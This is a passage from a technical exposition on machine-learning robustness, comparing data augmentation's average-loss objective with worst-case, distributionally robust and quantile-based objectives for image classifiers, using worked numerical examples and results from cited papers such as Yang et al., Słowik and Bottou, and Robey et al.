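Suppose a predictor has to output the same number $c$ for every input, and that people will use it under two conditions. The correct answer is 0 under one condition and 1 under the other, so with squared error the losses are $c^2$ and $(c-1)^2$. If 90% of the training examples come from the condition where the answer is 0, ordinary training minimises

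$$0.9\,c^2+0.1\,(c-1)^2,$$

which is lowest at $c=0.1$. The average loss there is only 0.09, but the loss under the rarer condition is 0.81. The worst-case objective is lowest where the two losses are equal, at $c=0.5$, and both are then 0.25. Training on equal numbers of examples from the two conditions also gives $c=0.5$, so an average with the right weights solves this worst-case problem exactly.

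The weights mattered only because the predictor had to give the same output under both conditions. If it receives the condition as an input, it can give a separate output for each, and outputs of 0 and 1 give zero loss under both. These outputs minimise the maximum loss and also the average loss for every pair of positive weights, including 0.9 and 0.1.

### When one predictor is best under every transformation

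The same reasoning applies to augmentation. Let $L_t(f)$ be the expected loss of predictor $f$ when transformation $t$ acts on every photograph, and let $\pi_t$ be the probability that augmentation draws $t$. Suppose some predictor $f^*$ is best under every transformation, so that $L_t(f^*)\le L_t(f)$ for all $t$ and $f$. The inequality still holds after averaging over $t$ with weights $\pi_t$ or taking the maximum, so $f^*$ minimises both the average and the worst-case loss.

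Augmentation might still return some other predictor $f$ with the same average loss. But then

$$\sum_t \pi_t\,\big(L_t(f)-L_t(f^*)\big)=0,$$

and since no term in the sum is negative, every term must be zero. So $f$ does exactly as well as $f^*$ under each transformation that augmentation can draw. If it can draw all of them, every minimiser of the average also solves the worst-case problem.

The converse is false, because a predictor can solve the worst-case problem without minimizing the average loss. Suppose dusk hides so much that no predictor has a loss below 0.25 on dim photographs, while a loss of zero is possible on upright ones. A predictor with a loss of 0.25 on both kinds solves the worst-case problem, although its loss on upright photographs is higher than it needs to be. Augmentation minimizes the average loss, so it would rule out this predictor, which is an advantage over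 the worst-case objective.

### The theorems for rotations and shifts

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, give conditions under which the two objectives coincide when each image may move to its own worst version, as in adversarial training. They call a predictor *invariant* if it gives the same output for every image in a transformation set. Their two theorems rest on these assumptions:

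1. The transformation sets do not overlap, so each image belongs to exactly one.
2. The model class contains every invariant function.
3. Within a transformation set, the distribution of the label is the same for every version of the image.
4. Every version in a set can occur in the data (full support).
5. The loss is injective, meaning that different outputs have different losses.

Theorem 1 needs only the first two. It states that every minimiser of the worst-case loss is invariant. To see why, take one transformation set and let $A$ be the collection of outputs that a predictor gives on it. The worst case picks the most harmful of these outputs for each label, so

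$$\mathbb{E}_Y\Big[\max_{a\in A}\ell(a,Y)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_{a\in A}\mathbb{E}_Y[\ell(a,Y)]\;\ge\;\min_{a}\mathbb{E}_Y[\ell(a,Y)].$$

A predictor that gives the same best output across the whole set attains the value on the right. If there is only one best output, any predictor that varies within the set does strictly worse. If several outputs tie, some varying predictors may do equally well, but an invariant one is still among the best.

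An invariant predictor has the same loss on every version of an image, so there is no worst version to search for. The second part of Theorem 1 uses this to show that minimising the ordinary average loss among invariant predictors solves the worst-case problem. Neural networks can rarely be made exactly invariant, so Yang and colleagues instead use a *consistency penalty*, an added loss term that increases when the outputs for two versions of one example differ. In their experiments, such penalties lowered the error on the worst rotations and shifts.

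Theorem 2 removes the restriction to invariant predictors. With assumption 3 added, a minimiser of the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss, so robustness does not reduce accuracy. With assumptions 4 and 5 as well, every minimiser of the ordinary loss is invariant and therefore solves the worst-case problem. Assumption 5 rules out ties. It is enough that each set has a single best output, as is always the case with squared error, where the best output is the average label. If we take the data to be the augmented photographs, the ordinary loss is the augmentation objective, and the theorem gives conditions under which augmentation and adversarial training have the same solutions. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

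### Hard cases for each assumption

A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so half turns violate assumption 3. Suppose that 90% of the digits in a dataset are sixes, with label 0, and 10% are nines, with label 1. A predictor that uses the shape can classify them perfectly. But if the transformation set includes half turns and keeps the labels, the two shapes fall into one set, and the worst-case solution must give both the same output. That output is the $c=0.1$ of the opening example, with an average loss of 0.09, so robustness reduces accuracy on the original digits here.

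Augmentation gives the same useless predictor if it turns each digit with probability one half, because sixes then make up 90% of the images of either shape and the best output for both is again 0.1. If it turns each digit with probability 0.2, the two objectives give different predictors, and augmentation's outputs about 0.03 for the six shape and 0.31 for the nine shape.

The probability of one half matters because it samples uniformly from a group, which is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. The half turn and the option of doing nothing form a group, but rotations of up to 30 degrees do not, since two in succession can make 60. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, by Chen, Dobriban and Lee, shows that training with transformations drawn uniformly from a group minimises the loss averaged over all versions of each example. After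 a uniform draw, the version in which an image appears carries no information about its label, so the augmented data satisfy assumption 3 whatever the original data were like. Augmentation and the worst case can therefore give exactly the same predictor even when the transformations destroy the label.

Small models can violate assumption 2. For example, suppose one photograph of a dog, with label 1, has brightness $x=1$ at dusk and $x=2$ in daylight. The model $f(x)=wx$ has losses $(w-1)^2$ at dusk and $(2w-1)^2$ in daylight, and it cannot output 1 at both brightness levels. Augmentation with equal weights gives $w=0.6$, with losses of 0.16 and 0.04. The worst-case solution is $w=2/3$, where both losses are about 0.11. A slightly larger model, $f(x)=b+wx$, can output 1 regardless of brightness, and $b=1$ and $w=0$ then minimize both objectives. Large neural networks are closer to this second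 model because they can represent a very wide range of functions.

When the other assumptions hold, full support is a weak requirement. Dimming one image in a thousand would be enough in theory, because a flexible predictor can get the rare dim images right without doing worse on the others. But training doesn't constrain the predictor on versions that never occur. If augmentation rotates images by exactly 0 or 30 degrees, a predictor that fails at 15 degrees can still have the lowest possible average loss. In practice, training also uses only a finite number of random draws for each photograph, so it will miss some versions even when every angle has positive probability.

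The first assumption is hard to satisfy with a rule such as "up to 30 degrees either way". A photograph tilted by 20 degrees has its own range, from −10 to 50 degrees, which overlaps with the range of the upright photograph. If sixes occur at every angle, six steps of 30 degrees lead from a 6 to a 9, and a predictor that is constant over every range must give both the same output. Yang and colleagues avoid this by defining each set through the images that actually occur. Since nobody knows where in its set an image lies, their training procedure searches a wider range around it, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Balls of small pixel changes can overlap in the same way, so their theorem does not contradict earlier examples in which robustness to pixel changes lowers accuracy even with unlimited data.

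### Least favourable distributions

In the brightness example equal weights missed the worst-case solution, but other weights reach it. If daylight versions make up one third of the training data, the average loss is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(w-1)^2+\tfrac{1}{3}(2w-1)^2,$$

and its minimum is at $w=2/3$. Statisticians call such a mixture *least favourable*: it is the mixture of conditions on which even the best predictor has the highest loss. In the opening example, if the rarer condition makes up a share $q$ of the data, the best constant is $c=q$ and its average loss is $q(1-q)$. This is highest at $q=1/2$, where it equals 0.25, the worst-case value found before.

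For any collection of losses,

$$\max_{q}\,\min_f\,\sum_t q_t L_t(f)\;\le\;\min_f\,\max_t\,L_t(f),$$

where $q$ ranges over all weightings of the conditions. To see this, apply the worst-case solution to any mixture. Its average loss there is at most its maximum, and the best predictor for that mixture does at least as well. When the two sides are equal, the worst-case solution is a minimiser of the average loss under the least favourable weights.

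Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, explain where the weights come from. Suppose $w^*$ solves the worst-case problem for a finite number of conditions. If no weighted average of the gradients of the conditions' losses at $w^*$ were zero, some direction would reduce all the losses at once. Moving that way would lower the maximum, which is impossible at a solution. So there are weights for which the average loss has zero gradient at $w^*$. In the opening example, the gradients at $c=0.5$ are 1 and −1, so equal weights cancel them. If the losses are convex in the parameters, any point where the average loss has zero gradient is a minimum, so $w^*$ also solves an ordinary training problem on reweighted data. The result extends to infinite families of distributions under some conditions on the loss, provided that nearly all the probability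 stays within a bounded region, as it does for images.

Without convexity there may be no suitable weights. Suppose there are only three predictors, with these losses:

| Predictor | condition 1 | condition 2 | highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The worst-case solution is F, but for any weights either D or E has an average loss of at most 0.5, so minimizing a weighted average never selects F. Słowik and Bottou give a smooth example, in which the losses are $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$ plus a tiny quadratic term. The maximum of the two is lowest at $w=0$, but the equally weighted average has a peak there, so gradient descent on the average moves away from the solution. They suspect such cases are rare in very large networks, but say this needs more evidence.

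Another way around the problem is to optimise over functions instead of parameters. A network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, but squared error and cross-entropy are convex in its outputs. *MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) therefore optimises over all bounded functions, and proves that the two sides are equal for a finite number of distributions and a bounded loss. The least favourable mixture is then the one whose labels are hardest to predict from the inputs. For squared error, this is the mixture with the highest average variance of $y$ given $x$, which is $q(1-q)$ in the opening example, and for cross-entropy, it is the one with the highest entropy of $y$ given $x$.

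Both quantities are concave in the mixture weights, so a gradient method can find the best weights. Thudi and Maddison fit a separate model to each distribution, use those models to estimate the weights, and then either train a new model on the weighted mixture or combine the existing ones. On tabular datasets whose groups differed moderately in their labels, the method improved the test accuracy of boosted decision trees by a relative 2.3 to 5.9%. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the final model fits the mixture optimally.

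Least favourable distributions also exist for adversarial perturbations of individual inputs. Frank and Niles-Weed prove this for two classes and perturbations within a small ball in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022). In the version stated in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), the solution is one classifier and two perturbed distributions, one for each class. The same perturbed data are worst for every optimal classifier, and Frank and Niles-Weed suggest this helps explain why images altered to fool one network often fool another.

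### Every average solves some worst-case problem

Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse. Take any weighted average of the losses and any local minimum $w^*$ of it. Then $w^*$ is also a local minimum of

$$\max_t\,\big\{L_t(w)-r_t\big\},\qquad r_t=L_t(w^*),$$

where $r_t$ is an allowance, a loss that one is prepared to accept under condition $t$. If this were false, some nearby $w$ would have a lower loss under every condition, and so a lower average. In the opening example, training with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 solves the worst-case problem for somebody who accepts a loss of 0.81 under the rarer condition but only 0.01 under the common one.

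Any augmentation scheme is a worst-case method for some set of allowances, so calling it one means little unless someone would choose those allowances. Unequal allowances can be sensible. If one camera is so poor that no model does well on its pictures, the plain maximum depends on that camera alone, and training may give up a lot of accuracy on the other cameras for a tiny gain on it. Słowik and Bottou recommend training a separate model on each condition and using the loss it achieves as the allowance. This is feasible for a handful of subpopulations but not for the infinitely many perturbations of an image, where the hard part is deciding which perturbations should count.

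### Letting the distribution follow the model

Least favourable weights are fixed, but finding them in advance requires knowing how hard each condition is. Robey and colleagues instead recompute the distribution of perturbations as the model changes. If the square of the loss has a finite average, the optimal distribution for an example $(x,y)$ follows the threshold rule described earlier:

$$\lambda^*(\delta\mid x,y)=\frac{\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)-\mu(x,y)\big]_+}{\gamma(x,y)},$$

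where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The constant $\gamma$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lowering it raises the threshold $\mu$, which moves probability towards the worst perturbations.

The formula depends on the parameters $\theta$, so the distribution shifts during training. In the earlier example, the dog's losses were 0.2 upright, 0.9 tilted and 0.4 dim, and with $\mu=0.3$ the procedure draws the tilted version six times out of seven. If training then lowers the tilted loss to 0.35 and leaves the others unchanged, the tilted loss exceeds the threshold by 0.05 and the dim loss by 0.1, so the procedure draws the dim version two times out of three. Augmentation with fixed probabilities would keep drawing the tilted version as often as before.

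Computing $\mu$ and $\gamma$ for every example is impractical, so Robey and colleagues set $\mu$ to zero and draw perturbations with a noisy version of projected gradient descent. They tested this method against small pixel changes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With one setting, the trained model classified 85.0% of unaltered images and 50.1% of attacked ones correctly, compared with 83.8% and 48.1% for standard adversarial training. Their algorithm also enforces a limit on the loss for unaltered images, so the sampling accounts for only part of the improvement.

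### Worst-case objectives that return the ERM classifier

The average and the worst case can also agree because the worst-case objective is badly designed. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, show that this happens when the uncertainty set is a divergence ball of radius $\rho$. Suppose a classifier gets a share $e$ of the examples wrong, and count each error as a loss of 1 and each correct answer as 0. The worst reweighting then raises the weight of all the errors equally. For a $\chi^2$ ball the worst-case error rate is

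$$e+\sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)}$$

until it reaches 1. With $\rho=0.5$, an ordinary error rate of 10% becomes 31%, and one of 20% becomes 48%. The worst-case rate depends only on $e$ and rises with it, so the classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution also wins in the worst case. Hu and colleagues prove this for all divergences of this type.

In practice, training uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy because counts of errors are hard to minimise, but this does not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the predictor, the worst-case objective still has a solution that makes the same classifications as the best classifier for the training distribution. For limited data and ordinary models with a single output, they show that any stationary point of the worst-case objective is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss,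 which penalises large errors more heavily. A steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers. It can still improve the decision boundary of a limited model, which is compatible with the gain on typewritten digits that Duchi and Namkoong found.

The problem arises because the weight of each example can change separately. Hu and colleagues propose dividing the data into groups and giving every example in a group the same weight. For a $\chi^2$ ball of moderate radius, the worst-case error rate is then the ordinary error rate plus $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the error rates across groups. Suppose the groups are upright, tilted and dim photographs in equal shares. One classifier gets 20% wrong in each group, and another gets 5%, 5% and 50% wrong. Both have an average error of 20%, and with separate weights and $\rho=0.5$ both have a worst-case error of 48%. With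 group weights the worst-case errors are 20% and 35%, so minimising the worst-case error now selects the classifier with the same error rate in every group.

Hu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using the classes as groups and a KL ball with a radius of 0.5. On Adult, a dataset of census records, ERM and the method with separate weights both had an error of 30.4% under the worst permitted change in class frequencies. Group weights lowered this error to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. Group weights did not help on a dataset of satellite images, where they gave 39.6%, compared with 39.5% for ERM and 47.9% for separate weights.

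## How far the average can fall short of the worst case in theory

When no single predictor is best under every transformation, the average loss can be far below the worst-case loss. Linear regression is a good first case for measuring this gap because both losses have exact formulas.

### Small perturbations of a linear model

The linear predictor $w^\top x$ has residual $e=y-w^\top x$ and squared-error loss $e^2$. Adding Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the inputs raises the average loss by $\sigma^2\|w\|^2$, as shown in the comparison with ridge regression.

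Now suppose an opponent can move each input by any $\delta$ of length at most $\rho$. The residual becomes $e-w^\top\delta$, and the largest value that $w^\top\delta$ can take is $\rho\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the *dual norm* of the weights. If $\rho$ limits the ordinary length of $\delta$, the dual norm is the ordinary length of $w$. If $\rho$ limits the change to any single pixel, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. The opponent chooses the sign that makes the residual larger, so

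$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}(e-w^\top\delta)^2=\big(|e|+\rho\|w\|_*\big)^2=e^2+2\rho\,\|w\|_*\,|e|+\rho^2\|w\|_*^2.$$

Averaged over $n$ examples, the worst case therefore adds

$$2\rho\,\|w\|_*\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|e_i|\;+\;\rho^2\|w\|_*^2$$

to the ordinary loss. When $\rho$ is small, the first term dominates, and it is proportional to $\rho$. The penalty from noise is proportional to $\sigma^2$.

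Suppose the weights have length 1 and the residuals have size 0.5. With $\sigma=\rho=0.1$, noise adds 0.01 to the loss and the opponent adds 0.11. With $\sigma=\rho=0.01$, noise adds 0.0001 and the opponent adds 0.0101. Reducing $\sigma$ and $\rho$ tenfold therefore makes the noise penalty 100 times smaller but the worst-case penalty only about 11 times smaller, so the ratio of the worst-case penalty to the noise penalty grows from 11 to 101.

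The two penalties differ in order because of the gradient of the loss. A small step $\delta$ changes any smooth loss by roughly its gradient times $\delta$, plus a term in the square of $\delta$. Random steps go uphill as often as downhill, so the gradient term averages to zero and only the squared term remains. The opponent always chooses an uphill step, so the gradient term stays. It disappears only if the gradient is zero, which for squared error means the model fits the example perfectly, and both penalties are then quadratic.

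Stronger noise can partly make up for this. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.33 would add the same penalty, 0.11, as an opponent with $\rho=0.1$. But the two penalties depend on $w$ in different ways, so no single noise level matches the opponent for every predictor.

Hanselle and colleagues derive the same first-order term but attribute it to a 1-Wasserstein ball. That ball allows a few examples to move very far, so the worst-case squared error is infinite on an unbounded input space. The formula with the mean absolute residual applies instead to the ∞-Wasserstein ball, which limits how far each example can move.

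A more general expansion comes from Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations*. For smooth losses on a bounded input space and a ball of order $p$, they show that the worst case adds approximately

$$\rho\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_x\ell_i\|_*^{\,p^*}\Big)^{1/p^*},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1{p^*}=1.$$

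With $p=2$ and squared error, this gives $2\rho\|w\|_*$ times the root-mean-square residual. The root-mean-square residual is at least as large as the mean absolute residual, because a limit on the average squared move lets the opponent move badly fitted examples farther than the others. As $p$ grows, $p^*$ approaches 1 and the residual term approaches the mean absolute residual.

Some augmentations add no penalty. Hanselle and colleagues show that Mixup does not change the solution of linear least squares if the model has an intercept. The Mixup objective is a multiple of the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the squared mean residual. Ordinary least squares already makes the mean residual zero, so the same weights minimise both parts. A linear model trained with Mixup is therefore no more robust than one trained without it. The result depends on linearity and squared error, and fails for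 logistic regression.

### Augmentation as averaging plus a variance penalty

Rotations and crops do not have zero mean like Gaussian noise, but a similar calculation works if one averages the features of the transformed images. Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, study a linear classifier on top of features $\phi(x)$. Let $\psi(x)=\mathbb{E}_t[\phi(t(x))]$ be the average feature vector over all the transformed versions of $x$. Expanding the augmented loss around $\psi(x)$ gives

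$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\ell(w^\top\phi(t(x)),y)\big]\approx \ell\big(w^\top\psi(x),y\big)+\tfrac12\,\ell''\big(w^\top\psi(x)\big)\,\mathrm{Var}_t\big[w^\top\phi(t(x))\big],$$

where $\ell''$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output. There is no first-order term, because deviations from an average cancel. So augmentation trains on averaged features and adds a penalty on how much the output varies between versions of the same image. This resembles the consistency penalties discussed earlier, but here the penalty arises without anyone adding it to the objective.

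For squared error, the average loss is exactly the squared error of the mean output plus the variance of the outputs. Suppose a model should output 1 for a dog, and outputs 1.0 when the photograph is upright, 0.9 when it is dim and 0.2 when it is tilted. The mean output is 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09, and the variance is about 0.127. Their sum is about 0.217, which is the average of the three losses, 0, 0.01 and 0.64. The worst-case loss is 0.64, about three times the average.

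For logistic regression, the variance penalty can be very weak because $\ell''=q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 at $q=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $q=0.99$. Once a model is confident about an image on average, the penalty hardly discourages the remaining variation between versions of that image.

In the example with the dog, the worst loss could not have been more than three times the average, because each version contributes a third of its loss to the average and losses are never negative. In general, if augmentation draws each transformation on a finite list with probability at least $\pi_{\min}$, the highest loss is at most $1/\pi_{\min}$ times the average. For uniform draws from the earlier grid of 775 rotations and shifts, the factor is 775. When the transformations form a continuum, the probabilities alone don't limit the ratio of the worst loss to the average,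 because the loss can be very high on a region that random draws almost never reach.

### Why the number of directions matters

For changes to individual pixels, random draws almost never reach the harmful region. Suppose $\delta$ has length $r$ and points in a uniformly random direction in $d$ dimensions. The square of the score change $w^\top\delta$ is then $r^2\|w\|^2/d$ on average, since the length of $\delta$ is spread evenly over $d$ perpendicular directions and only one of them affects the score. A typical random change therefore moves the score by about

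$$\frac{r\|w\|}{\sqrt d},$$

while the worst change moves it by $r\|w\|$. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ dimensions, so the worst change has about 55 times the effect of a random one of the same length.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend this to perturbations that are partly random and partly chosen. They draw a random subspace with $m$ dimensions and look for the shortest perturbation inside it that changes the classifier's answer. For linear classifiers, its length is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times that of the shortest perturbation overall. With $m=1$ the direction is random and the factor is about $\sqrt d$, although it varies widely between draws. If the search covers 1% of the dimensions, the factor falls to about 10. Noise that is almost entirely random can therefore still be dangerous if an opponent controls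 a small part of it.

The same relation holds for nonlinear classifiers if their decision boundaries are nearly flat, and how flat they must be depends on $m$. A random perturbation must be much longer than the worst one to reach the boundary, so the boundary must not bend much over that longer distance. Fawzi and colleagues tested the relation on four image networks of the time, using subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions. The mean ratio of the two lengths was always within 10% of $\sqrt{d/m}$.

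These differences in length produce enormous differences in probability. Suppose a flat boundary lies at a distance of $r/2$ from an image in 3,072 dimensions. The worst perturbation of length $r$ reaches the boundary halfway along its length, but fewer than one in $10^{166}$ random perturbations of length $r$ crosses it, so no training run could find such a perturbation by random sampling.

Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, work out what this means for training. The *margin* of a classifier is the smallest distance from a training example to the decision boundary. They consider linear classifiers that fit the training data and $N$ noisy copies perfectly, where each copy is a perturbation of length $r$, and ask how large a margin this guarantees. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the guaranteed margin is at most

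$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N+2\ln(1/\eta)}{d}}.$$

With $d=3{,}072$ and $\eta=0.01$, a million copies guarantee a margin of at most $0.11r$, and a billion at most $0.13r$. Guaranteeing a margin close to $r$ would require a number of copies that grows exponentially with the dimension. A training algorithm may still find a boundary with a larger margin, but the augmented data do not guarantee one.

Carefully chosen points do far better than random ones. Rajput and colleagues prove that $d+1$ added points, or 3,073 in this example, are enough to force the largest possible margin, but placing them requires knowing the best boundary in advance. Adversarial training instead uses the current model to search for useful points.

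Longer noise is a partial remedy. In 3,072 dimensions, even a million random perturbations ten times as long as the best margin are very unlikely to include one that crosses the best boundary. Rajput and colleagues show that with a well-chosen length, the number of copies needed to reach a constant fraction of the best margin grows only polynomially with the dimension. The length must stay below roughly $\sqrt d$ times the best margin, because beyond that the noisy copies of the two classes mix and no linear boundary separates them.

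Rotations and shifts have only three parameters: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. Suppose a classifier fails only when each parameter lies in a particular half of its range. One random draw in eight then lands in the failing region. With 3,072 independent parameters, as for pixel changes, the share would be $2^{-3072}$. Random augmentation therefore has a reasonable chance of approximating the worst case for rotations and shifts, but very little chance for pixel changes.

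### How often sampling misses a failure

A low number of parameters does not rule out small failing regions, especially since the loss can be so jagged for rotations and shifts. If a region covers a share $p$ of the transformations, $k$ independent draws all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^k.$$

A test that tries ten random transformations per image will pass an image 60% of the time if the model fails on 5% of the transformations, and 90% of the time if it fails on 1% of them. Finding at least one failure with 95% probability takes 59 random transformations in the first case and 299 in the second.

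Suppose training draws one augmentation of each image on every pass through the data. For a region drawn 1% of the time, the probability of missing it entirely is 37% after 100 passes and close to zero after 1,000. But seeing the region occasionally may not be enough. Ordinary augmentation gives it only 1% of the training steps for that image, so a model can fail on the region and still lower its average loss by doing slightly better on the other 99%.

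Worst-of-$k$ training uses transformations from a small failing region more often. If the region contains the highest losses, training uses a transformation from it whenever at least one of the $k$ draws lands there. With $k=10$, this happens in 9.6% of steps for a 1% region and in 40% for a 5% region. The region's weight therefore rises by a factor of at most $k$, and by nearly $k$ when the region is small.

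### Objectives between the average and the maximum

Worst-of-$k$ training is one of several objectives that lie between the average and the maximum. They are easiest to compare on a single image. Suppose the image's loss $L$ under a random transformation is 0.1 with probability 90%, 1 with probability 9% and 5 with probability 1%.

| Objective | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $\mathbb{E}[L]$ | 0.23 |
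| $L^q$ norm, $q=2$ | $(\mathbb{E}[L^q])^{1/q}$ | 0.59 |
| Quantile, $\rho=0.05$ | smallest $u$ with $P(L>u)\le\rho$ | 1.00 |
| Log-sum-exp tilting, $s=1$ | $\frac1s\log\mathbb{E}[e^{sL}]$ | 1.00 |
| Worst-of-$k$, $k=10$ | $\mathbb{E}[\max(L_1,\dots,L_k)]$ | 1.07 |
| Conditional value at risk, $\rho=0.05$ | mean loss over the worst share $\rho$ | 1.80 |
| Maximum | $\max L$ | 5.00 |

From here on, $\rho$ is a share of the transformations, no longer a radius. Tilting applies the earlier formula $A_\tau$, with $s=1/\tau$, to the transformations of one image instead of to groups. The $L^q$ norm equals the average at $q=1$ and approaches the maximum as $q$ grows.

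*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the worst case over the capped reweightings described earlier, applied to transformations instead of examples. No transformation can become more than $1/\rho$ times as likely. Worst-of-$k$ training never multiplies a weight by more than $k$, so its objective is at most the CVaR with $\rho=1/k$. In the example, the CVaR with $\rho=1/10$ is the mean loss over the worst tenth of transformations, which is 1.40, while the worst-of-10 objective is 1.07.

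The quantile does not depend on how large the losses above it are. If the highest loss in the example were 500 instead of 5, the quantile would still be 1, while the average would rise to 5.18 and the CVaR to 100.8. So the quantile can be lower than the average, although it is meant to be a stricter criterion.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, nevertheless argue for the quantile because its parameter $\rho$ is easy to interpret. With $\rho=0.01$, the model must have a low loss on 99% of the perturbations of each example. The parameters $q$ and $s$ have no such interpretation. Robey and colleagues also report that the $L^q$ norm is hard to compute during training and that the gradients of the tilted loss become unstable when $s$ is large.

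### Robustness to most perturbations

In the simplest version of their method, Robey and colleagues count an example as a failure if the classifier gets more than a share $\rho$ of its perturbed versions wrong. If $\pi$ is the distribution of perturbations, the objective is

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{P_{\delta\sim\pi}\big(f(x+\delta)\ne y\big)>\rho\big\}\Big].$$

For other losses, they minimise the quantile from the table, averaged over examples. They call this quantile the $\rho$-essential supremum. Setting $\rho=0$ gives the worst case over all perturbations except a set with probability zero.

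In high dimensions, this is much less demanding than protecting against the worst case. For a linear classifier in 3,072 dimensions, 99% of random perturbations of length $r$ move an example less than about $0.04r$ towards the boundary, so protecting against that 99% is equivalent to protecting against the worst perturbation of length $0.04r$. Robey and colleagues prove a related result for two classes that form Gaussian clouds. As the dimension $d$ grows, the extra error from requiring robustness shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ for any fixed $\rho$ between zero and one half, but it does not shrink for $\rho=0$.

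For any $\rho_0$ between 0 and 1/2, they also construct a class of predictors for which worst-case learning needs a number of training examples proportional to $\log(1/\rho_0)$, while learning with $\rho$ between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$ needs only a constant number, as ordinary learning does. This shows that the advantage exists for some classes, but not that it holds for all.

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove that for every $\rho$ below 1 there is a very simple class of classifiers, with VC dimension at most 1, that no amount of data makes learnable under this objective if the learner has to return a member of the class. A VC dimension of at most 1 means that the members of the class cannot label any two inputs in all four possible ways. Ordinary learning succeeds on every class with a finite VC dimension.

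The construction relies on the sharp threshold. Around each of many points, every classifier in the class gets exactly a share $\rho$ of the perturbations wrong, which still counts as a success. Around some of these points, each classifier also gets a small additional share wrong, which turns the success into a failure. Choosing where to add these errors can produce every pattern of successes and failures with very simple classifiers. Raman and colleagues show that this difficulty disappears for losses that change gradually with the share of wrong answers, because the additional errors hardly affect them. For such losses, choosing the predictor with the lowest robust loss on the training data works for every class with a finite VC dimension.

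The quantile is also hard to optimise, because it does not change smoothly with the parameters. Robey and colleagues therefore minimise CVaR, which is the tightest convex upper bound on it and has the form

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\pi}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)-\alpha\big]_+\Big\}.$$

For each training image, the algorithm draws several random perturbations and adjusts $\alpha$ by a few gradient steps, until about a fraction $\rho$ of the losses exceed it. It then updates the network using only the perturbations whose losses exceed $\alpha$. Finding $\alpha$ is a convex problem for any network, unlike finding the worst perturbation.

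Robey and colleagues tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. The last column below gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Attacked images | 99% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| ERM with random noise | 94.2% | 1.1% | 79.2% |
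| Adversarial training | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

The new method had the best result in the last column and lost little accuracy on unaltered images, but it gave no protection against attacks. On handwritten digits, it scored only slightly higher than adversarial training in the last column (98.5% compared with 98.3%), and its accuracy under attack was much lower (26.0% compared with 94.5%).

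In a larger comparison, *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models on seven datasets and conclude that adversarial training usually gives better robustness to random perturbations than methods designed for that purpose. They object that Robey and colleagues' code includes images that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation, and they leave these out, which changes the results a great deal. The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for one network type and the corresponding share of all test images, which is the product of the first two columns.

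| Training method | Unaltered images | Robust to 99%, among those classified correctly | Robust to 99%, among all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| CVaR training | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% |

Adversarial training has the highest figure in the third column and the lowest in the fourth because its correct answers are very stable but it gives fewer of them. Random noise scores highest when all test images are counted. CVaR training does worse than random noise on all three measures and took 61 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for adversarial training and 3 for random noise.

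Zhang and colleagues found that, under noise four times as large as in training, the adversarially trained network kept 94.9% of its correct answers on average, compared with 70.5% after training with random noise and 68.3% after CVaR training. This is expected geometrically, since a network that withstands the worst small change should withstand much larger random ones. However, withstanding random changes does not guarantee withstanding the worst one, and the networks trained with random noise and with CVaR had zero accuracy under the strongest attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, a 2026 paper, also describes near-zero worst-case robustness after training with random perturbations, and notes that few methods aim directly at robustness to most perturbations.

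### Is less than the worst case enough?

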